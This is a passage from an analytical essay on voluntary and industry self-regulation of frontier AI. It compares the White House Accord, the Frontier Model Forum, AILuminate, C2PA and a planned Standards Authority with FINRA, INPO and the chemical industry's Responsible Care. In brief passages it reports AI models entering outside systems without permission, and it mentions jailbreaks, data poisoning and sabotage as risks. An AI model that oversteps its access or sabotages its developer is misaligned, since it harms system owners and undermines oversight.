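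The Accord is weakest on verification. The auditors report to the board committee, and neither the text nor the timetable requires anyone to publish their findings. Only the roadmap has to be announced. The task force may learn more in private, but the public would have to trust a government that helped write the pledge and wants it to succeed. Most of this could be fixed without a new law if each company also pledged to name its auditor, publish the scope of the contract, and release a summary of the findings by a fixed date.

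If someone repeated Wang and colleagues' study for the Accord in 2027, the six companies would probably score well, because most of the dated steps are easy to complete and announce. A high score would be real progress for a company that previously had no outside auditor. But readers would learn much less from it about whether the auditor had found any problems or whether the company had fixed them.

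### The administration's case and its critics

The administration wants to work with developers instead of regulating them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, says that America's private sector leads the world in AI and that government should not stifle it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

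The strongest point in the Accord's favour is its speed. The six companies went from signatures to dated commitments in just over nine weeks, and the first deadlines fall about a month after that. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time, let alone staffed an agency to enforce it. The Accord also asks for outside auditors, though nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer. A detailed law could lock in the wrong method, while companies that try several under a loose agreement may discover which ones work. This argument depends on the companies publishing enough for others to learn from their attempts.

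Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Others doubt that the companies should police themselves, given their recent record. Three of the six companies had disclosed that their models had entered outside systems without permission, and on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between 17 and 20 September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

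Defenders can reply that the signatories have more to lose than they did in 2023. They made their promises in person to a president who has considerable power over their business and is willing to use it. Fear of angering him may well deter breaches more than anything in the earlier pledges did. But this deterrent is unpredictable, since he could overlook a serious breach by a company he likes and punish a trivial one by a company he doesn't.

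Political donations make that discretion harder to trust. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. There's no evidence that the donation led to leniency, and OpenAI has at times asked for stricter rules. But under the Accord, the administration can say nothing when a donor's company misses a deadline, whereas a regulator applying a statute would have to give reasons that a court could review.

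## Industry associations that cannot punish their members

Unlike a pledge to a government, an industry association has its own staff and budget, so it can work on a problem for years, even when the government changes. But the main AI associations can't fine a member or stop it from releasing a model, so they depend on companies finding their work useful.

### What an association can do without penalties

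Companies can use an association to warn one another about attacks, agree on definitions, write down good practice and build tools they all need. Each company has a reason to take part even if nobody forces it to. If a developer discovers a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, it loses little by telling them, and one of them may later warn it about another.

Shared tools can also make a promise easier to keep. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests, against an expected loss of $80 million. If tests built jointly by the industry took only two weeks, skipping them would gain the developer about $50 million, so it would do better to run them. The association would have lowered G in the condition G < p × L without changing the penalty. This doesn't help when a model fails its tests and the company wants to release it anyway,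 because faster tests don't reduce the money it would lose by holding back a finished product.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six were still the only members in mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, which also sets out what an applicant must do:

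- Show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- Acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- Show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that these reviews may delay or suspend a deployment.
- Support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
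- Take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be up to about a year behind the leader and still qualify. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and says it does not lobby.

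Members' fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees it. If one company fell short, its own representative and those of its rivals would have to decide what to do. Around the time of the Forum's launch, its founders promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The Forum's 2026 account of its governance mentions only the members' board.

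The entry conditions come with no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for expelling a member. They are also easy to keep. Four members have weakened or dropped promises to pause, but the Forum requires only that a safety review "may lead to" a delay, so a company whose reviews never delayed anything could claim to comply. Griffin (2023), who ran public policy at Mozilla, predicted this kind of weakness in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, when the Forum was a few weeks old. He wrote that without penalties or a watchdog, promises of AI safety amounted to a "handshake agreement".

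The Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive achievement is an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share sensitive information. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that members may share: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and evidence that models have developed dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or acting without human control. Companies need a formal agreement partly because competition law makes private exchanges between rivals risky.

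Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They also used the agreement to work out how models should handle dual-use requests, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. But it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members exchanged or how many of them led a company to change a model.

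The incidents of summer 2026 gave some indication of the channel's limits. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own. A private warning between members could have started that search earlier, but there is no public sign of one. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to tell its rivals sooner, such as an unfinished investigation.

In an issue brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing, because a single mechanism would suit none of them. The distinction is reasonable, since a company will describe a flaw more freely to engineers who can help fix it than to officials who might punish the company. But it also means the Forum's information-sharing channel was never meant to hold members to account. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress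 in June that trusted channels were needed to carry information from the industry to the public. By his account (Meserole, 2026), the public gets what the Forum puts on its website, while information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats goes through the private channel.

The Forum's other work includes technical reports on safety frameworks and a fund for outside safety research, which made its first grants in 2024. Forum members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' study, but the Forum may have had little to do with that.

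### An association with critics inside it

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016, has more than 100 partners, including universities, news organisations and campaign groups. These outside groups can therefore object while a code is still a draft, and they may raise harms that a company's engineers had not considered.

In February 2023 the partnership published a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered by AI. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among its first backers. Under the framework, companies should tell people when media is synthetic and avoid certain harmful uses. Backers also agree to write case studies of how they applied it. These give outsiders more detail than a signature does, but each company chooses its own case and writes the account itself.

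The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It said civil society's role had been shrinking and that it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. A campaign group can embarrass the companies by leaving, but it can do so only once. It then has no say in what the partnership drafts next, and the companies are still members.

### Safety grades from a common test

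MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, began by benchmarking the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. The requests cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons wrote 24,000 of them and keeps half secret so developers can't train their models on the answers. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules.

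The grade depends on how a chatbot compares with a reference built from two of the safer small models that anyone can download. If the reference responds badly to 2 per cent of requests, a chatbot that does so between 1 and 3 per cent of the time gets "good", and one below 1 per cent gets "very good". A chatbot gets "excellent" only if it responds badly to fewer than one request in a thousand. None of the models in the first published results met that standard.

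A definite rule and a repeatable test remove much of the argument over whether a company has done what it said. If Forum members promised that each model would earn a grade of "very good" before release, outsiders would know when one of them had failed. But the test covers only hazards that can be expressed as short written requests. It can't show whether a model would sabotage its developer, and a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with a disguised one. In October 2025, MLCommons tried common jailbreaks on 39 models in a draft of another test, and the share of safe responses fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

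### The life of a signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021, writes a technical standard for recording where an image, video or sound file came from. Google, Meta and OpenAI later joined its steering committee. Suppose someone uses an AI tool that follows the standard to make a picture of a flooded street:

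1. The tool writes a short record stating that AI made the picture, and which program did so.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate links that key to the company behind the tool. The tool stores the signed record inside the picture file.
4. The user crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program adds a second signed record, which describes the crop and contains the first record.
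5. A website that supports the standard checks the hash and the signature, looks up whether it should trust the signer, and shows readers a label with the picture's history.

The signature proves who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is true. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. The coalition also runs a programme that checks products before their makers can get certificates on its official trust list. Certificates give technical bodies a modest sanction that the Forum lacks, because a product that loses its certificate no longer passes the automatic check.

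Platforms usually lose the record between the fourth and fifth steps. When someone uploads a picture or video, the platform compresses it to save space and often saves a new file without the record. A screenshot also lacks the record. A platform could read the record before discarding it and add its own label, or software could use an invisible watermark in the picture to find the original record. Both methods work only if the platform chooses to use them.

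Journalists have tested how often this process results in a label that viewers see. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The same month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that several large platforms had correctly labelled about 30 per cent of the 516 AI-made posts it had placed on them. Google and Meta failed to label some posts made with their own tools.

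The high scores for labelling in Wang and colleagues' study reflect what companies published about their labels, not whether the labels reached viewers, so they don't contradict this. The coalition's standard made it easy to show that the platforms had failed, but joining the coalition doesn't oblige a platform to display anything.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

AI associations are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. The best evidence about associations that cannot punish their members comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studies such schemes, notes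 that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but decided by how much. Each year it graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association never expelled a member for falling short during the programme's first decade.

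King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used a government register in which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and followed 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted up to 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

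Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Before 1990, members and non-members cut their emissions at similar rates. After 1990, the non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and the members' rate by only about 2. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so the association could point to real progress even though its members had done little to speed it up.

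King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is good evidence that the programme did not make members improve faster, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

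### Why weak performers join

Economists use the term adverse selection for what happens when an offer mostly attracts the people whom the other side would least like to have. A voluntary scheme is vulnerable if outsiders can see who belongs to it but not how members behave. Take two invented companies, one clean and one dirty, and a scheme with a fee of $3 million:

| | Clean company | Dirty company |
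|---|---|---|
| Value of a better reputation | $2 million | $10 million |
| Fee | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cost of actually following the code | Nothing extra | $12 million |
| Result if nobody checks | Loses $1 million, so stays out | Gains $7 million by joining and ignoring the code |
| Result if the scheme expels cheats | Joins if membership becomes worth more than $3 million | Would lose $5 million, so stays out |

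When an association cannot expel members that break its rules, companies with poor practices gain more from joining than companies with good ones, because they have more to hide. Once it does expel rule-breakers, membership gives outsiders some evidence that a company follows the rules, and a company with good practices may find that worth the fee.

Evidence from other industries fits this explanation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade association programmes, which used data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history of expelling members who broke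 the rules. With only four programmes, Lenox and Nash could not rule out that other differences between the programmes explained the result, and Lenox presents the role of expulsion as an informed guess.

### Later studies and outside certification

Adverse selection also makes such programmes hard to evaluate. If companies with the most difficult pollution problems join, they may improve slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from these other reasons. Their method relies on companies joining as a whole. Suppose that local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less work left to do to meet the programme's requirements, so it is more likely to join. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution at Dow's plant in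 Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the programme probably caused the improvement.

Members' plants did not become cleaner. In the final version of the study, published in 2013, they released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the programme. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't use what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana, which may not be quite true.

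The same two economists reached a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

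The difference between accidents and pollution may come from who is harmed. An explosion damages the company's plant, injures its staff and makes the news, so managers have reason to adopt a safety practice once they learn of it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that explanation is right, AI associations should do best with problems that hurt the developer, such as theft of model weights, and worst with problems that mostly harm other people.

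The industry responded to criticism. In 2002, Terry Yosie of the trade association told The Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King, citing a federal report, has since said that his research with Lenox helped bring about reform (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). From 2005, every member had to have an outside firm certify its management system.

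Two studies of the change, covering 1996 to 2010, found no clear benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at members' plants with those at other plants, 821 in all, and found no statistically detectable effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined 1,136 facilities. They compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after certification began with the change at other facilities over the same years, and the difference was not statistically significant.

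Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But the results are a warning for AI companies that expect certification to fix weak self-regulation. The certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution, not whether it polluted less, so a company that had joined for its reputation could keep its certificate without cutting its emissions. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation.

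Responsible Care did protect the industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than it would have before, and that this harm decreased once the programme existed. The programme may have convinced investors that a member's accident reflected on that company and not on the whole industry. That helps companies, but it also relieves the shared pressure that led them to act.

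### Six companies instead of 160

Responsible Care had 160 member companies in 1996, many of them unknown to the public, while the Frontier Model Forum had six in mid-2025, all of them famous. This should make adverse selection less of a problem for the Forum, and the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that it does. In summer 2026, the four Forum members that the institute graded averaged 2.07 out of 4.3, compared with 0.64 for the five graded companies that were not on the Forum's 2025 list. The grades partly reward openness, and the institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, but there is no sign that the worst performers have rushed to join. The Forum's entry conditions help, since applicants must already have published safety guidelines.

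Fame doesn't solve the second problem Lenox describes, moral hazard. Once members enjoy the reputation that comes with belonging, they have less reason to keep up the effort. Chemical companies at least had to report their emissions to a public register. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is one of them. Journalists follow OpenAI far more closely than they followed most chemical companies, but they can't count how often its models misbehave in internal tests.

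Size also affects companies' motives. Lenox suggests that large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept Responsible Care alive, even though others took advantage of it, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. All the Forum's members are in that position, and after the break-ins of 2026 each had reason to want the others to be careful. But the companies that stayed out of Responsible Care were mostly small or made few chemicals, whereas xAI and DeepSeek stayed out of the Forum and trained powerful models. An accident at either company would damage the members' reputations too, and the Forum has no influence over them.

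Expelling members that fall short would conflict with the Forum's most useful work. Companies describe their own vulnerabilities in the private channel because nobody will use the information against them, and they would disclose much less if the Forum could expel them. Expelling Meta, for example, would also end the other members' access to Meta's warnings and deprive the Forum of one of its six sources of income. Discipline probably needs a separate body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the three companies, all founders of the Forum, were planning one modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

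## Industry bodies with power to discipline members

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that can fine them or bar them from the business. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry pays for it and it sets rules for its members and punishes those who break them. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Several people proposed a similar organisation for AI in 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning one.

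### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

Every brokerage firm and registered broker must be a member of FINRA to trade securities, as Thomas explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

A rule and a case under it pass through these stages:

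1. FINRA drafts a rule and publishes it. A major revision needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
2. FINRA's staff inspect firms, monitor trading and investigate suspected breaches.
3. If they find one, they bring charges. Most firms settle. Otherwise a panel hears the case, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.
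4. The panel can impose a fine, order the firm to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In June 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty at the time, for misleading customers, letting unsuitable customers trade options and failing to prevent long outages. That was about 7 per cent of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. A $70 million fine would not always deter a frontier developer. In the earlier example, the developer earned $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests, so it would still gain $30 million even if it were certain to be fined. Suspending the model would work better because the developer would lose the early sales that made the breach worthwhile.

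Expulsion is even harsher, since a firm that FINRA expels can hardly work as a broker in the United States. But FINRA mostly expels small firms. An AI body might hesitate to expel a company whose models are used in hospitals and government offices, and the company would know this, so the threat of expulsion would deter it less.

FINRA gained some of these powers over time, and the government gained more control over them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the change in an August 2026 article. In the 1930s Congress left stock exchanges and brokers largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation fell short of what markets needed, and in 1975 Congress let the SEC review many more rules and penalties and change rules itself. Firms could still avoid joining until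 1983, when Congress generally made membership compulsory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*.

### What the stockbrokers' regulator missed

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied price quotes for 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, a market run by FINRA's predecessor. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition could have cut it to 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its own dealers, and the dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more varied boards that included members of the public.

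Christie and Schultz could uncover this because the prices were public. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI models behave inside the companies that build them, so an AI industry body that was lenient with its members might go unnoticed for much longer.

Fraud can also go undetected under public supervision. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous Ponzi scheme from a firm that belonged to FINRA. Inspectors from both FINRA and the SEC missed it, despite repeated warnings from outsiders. FINRA then created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas argues that a fraudster could hide more easily among thousands of brokers than a developer could among a dozen. That is true of the company itself, but its internal models may be just as hard to find.

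### Inspectors from rival nuclear plants

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other operators to each plant for roughly two weeks. It then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO tells the company's chief executive the grade but does not make it public. At a closed annual meeting, the heads of the companies learn how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory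 Commission, a federal agency, can shut a plant.

Rees shows how much the institute depends on that agency to make its criticism effective. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left.

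Serious damage can go unnoticed even when an industry body and a government regulator both oversee a plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had caught it.

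The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence that an industry body can discipline its members and still get them to speak candidly. Operators describe their mistakes to INPO because it keeps them confidential, though bad performance still has consequences. The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to do the same. Most electricity companies have their own territories and can show their methods to one another without losing customers, but Anthropic would have good reason to object if Google's engineers spent two weeks reading its training code. An AI body would probably need its own inspectors, which means paying enough to hire them away from the companies.

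### Rivals who report misleading advertisements

BBB National Programs runs the National Advertising Division, which reviews whether national advertisers in the United States can support their claims. Most cases begin when a competitor pays a fee to complain, though the division also looks for misleading advertisements itself. Its lawyers examine the evidence from both sides and publish a summary of their decision. An advertiser that loses can appeal to a panel drawn mostly from the industry. The division can't fine anyone, but it refers companies that refuse to take part or comply to the Federal Trade Commission. By its own count, more than 90 per cent of companies comply with its decisions.

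The division has already ruled on AI products. In April 2025 it recommended that Apple stop advertising some features of Apple Intelligence as "available now", because customers did not yet have them. Two months later it examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75 per cent of people who used its Copilot assistant said it made them more productive. The division found that the survey behind the claim measured how productive people felt, not how much more they produced, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. Both companies disagreed with parts of the decisions but agreed to follow them.

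This scheme judges only what companies tell customers, so it could not challenge a developer on safety if the developer made no claims about it. But its reliance on complaints from competitors would suit AI well, because rival developers have the skill to test one another's released models and a commercial reason to report what they find. A safety body that had to investigate these complaints would be more likely to detect violations, without needing many more staff. It would also need to penalise frivolous complaints, since a company could file them to delay a rival's launch.

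### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on FINRA. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), developers would fund the body, which would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a board of independent technical experts would use the tests to review the models. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

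Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports on a similar US Treasury plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. The AI companies wanted more predictable treatment after June, when government export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that officials who publicly opposed a licensing agency for AI privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

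The Treasury plan left much unsettled, including what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. In late July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator, but they did not. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, and the companies went ahead without the government.

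Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already begun talks when Dario Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed three days later that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea. By the end of the month they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people to run it but had not set out how it would enforce its rules.

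Not every large developer wants such a body. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out of a voluntary authority, nobody could make it follow the standards, and members would still have to compete with it.

| | FINRA | INPO | National Advertising Division | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
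|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US brokerage firm, by law | All US nuclear operators; their insurer requires it | Any national advertiser that someone challenges | Three companies planning it |
| Public body behind it | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close plants | Federal Trade Commission receives referrals | None |
| How it checks | Inspections and trading data | Visits by teams that include peers | Rivals' complaints and its own monitoring | Standards for tests and incident reports; certified auditors |
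| Main penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Bad grades and higher premiums | Published decision and referral | Not set out |
| What the public sees | Rules and penalties | Very little | Summaries of decisions | Not set out |

The authority could still be useful for the White House Accord, whose signatories must appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company currently decides who is qualified. But if the authority starts in 2027, the companies will have hired their first auditors before it has certified any.

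An existing self-regulatory organisation may set AI safety rules before a new one does. Stock exchanges also write rules that need SEC approval, and Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a proposal that one exchange filed around the start of December. It would require a yearly independent examination of companies' policies and safeguards for AI risk, and public reports on them. However, an exchange's rules bind only the companies that list on it, so a developer that dislikes them can list elsewhere.

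### Whether a private authority can start alone

Critics of self-regulation object more to industry bodies replacing public rules than to the bodies themselves. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory organisations could be part of how governments regulate AI but never all of it. Steele worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

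The 2008 financial crisis tested voluntary supervision. From 2004 the SEC let the largest American investment banks opt in to a programme that monitored risk across each bank's whole group. All five of the big independent banks joined. By late September 2008 one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks and the last two had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had made clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Voluntary membership was not the only cause of the programme's failure, since it had other faults, including too few staff. But because banks could leave at any time, the SEC was poorly placed to make them borrow less while borrowing was profitable.

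The Washington Examiner article draws a more hopeful lesson from FINRA's history. Membership was not generally compulsory until 1983, so the article suggests that the administration could begin with a voluntary AI body, build the systems for testing models, and let Congress make participation compulsory later. Starting with a voluntary body is a sensible way to learn, but FINRA's history supports the plan less than it appears to. The stockbrokers' body was under SEC supervision from its beginning in the 1930s. The law also let its members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so brokers who stayed out lost business. The planned AI authority has no supervisor and no comparable way to make staying out expensive.

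Compulsory membership would do the most to change the race between developers. In the earlier model, a company that breaks a safety promise while its rivals comply earns more than any of them. If every developer had to belong, none could earn that extra profit by staying out, which is Thomas's main argument for a law. American membership rules would cover foreign companies that sell AI services in the United States but not a Chinese model that anyone can download, so they would reduce the pressure to keep up but not eliminate it.

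### Who would control the regulator

An AI body would probably have about a dozen members, whereas FINRA has more than 3,200. If it needed $300 million a year and divided the cost equally among 12 members, each would pay $25 million, or about 8 per cent of the budget. If membership were voluntary, a company that disliked a decision could threaten to leave and stop paying. A law that required every developer to join and pay would remove that threat, though the members could still influence the board.

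Thomas proposes giving each member a seat and adding independent directors approved by a supervising agency. He concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but replies that it could capture any regulator. He adds that technology companies already influence policy by lobbying in private, whereas his plan would make them argue for their rules in public. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes developers' expertise but says the government must have the final say on standards, because companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

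Smaller companies fear overly strict rules as much as weak ones. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sell models to businesses, so it has its own interest in who writes the rules.

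His fear has a precedent in the history of standards. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that an American fire-safety association might approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal for plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that such conduct could break competition law. An AI authority's founders could keep out rivals less openly, for example by requiring tests that cost $20 million for every model.

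Thomas thinks this danger is small at the frontier, because a company that spends billions on a model can afford the tests. That is true of a new company trying to overtake OpenAI, but may not be true of one with a modest model that a badly drawn threshold also covers. Who falls under the rules therefore matters as much as the rules themselves. The Washington Examiner article argues that members should not decide this, and Thomas would have a law set the thresholds by measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending.

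### When cooperation breaks competition law

Competition law usually lets rival companies agree on how to test a product for safety, provided the test is fair and they don't use it to exclude competitors. An agreement to limit what they sell is far riskier legally, even if they sincerely believe it protects the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court held that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous.

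The planned Standards Authority could therefore publish test methods at little legal risk. It would face a greater risk if it told members to delay their next models together, which Hassabis considers one of its possible tasks. Refusing to deal with companies that don't join could also look like an illegal boycott. The authority could ask the Justice Department whether it intended to object, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a rival from suing.

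FINRA avoids much of this problem because Congress created the structure by statute and the SEC supervises it. Thomas wants the same protection for AI. Government oversight would give the authority legitimacy and also let companies agree on restraint that they could not safely agree on by themselves.

### Constitutional limits on private power

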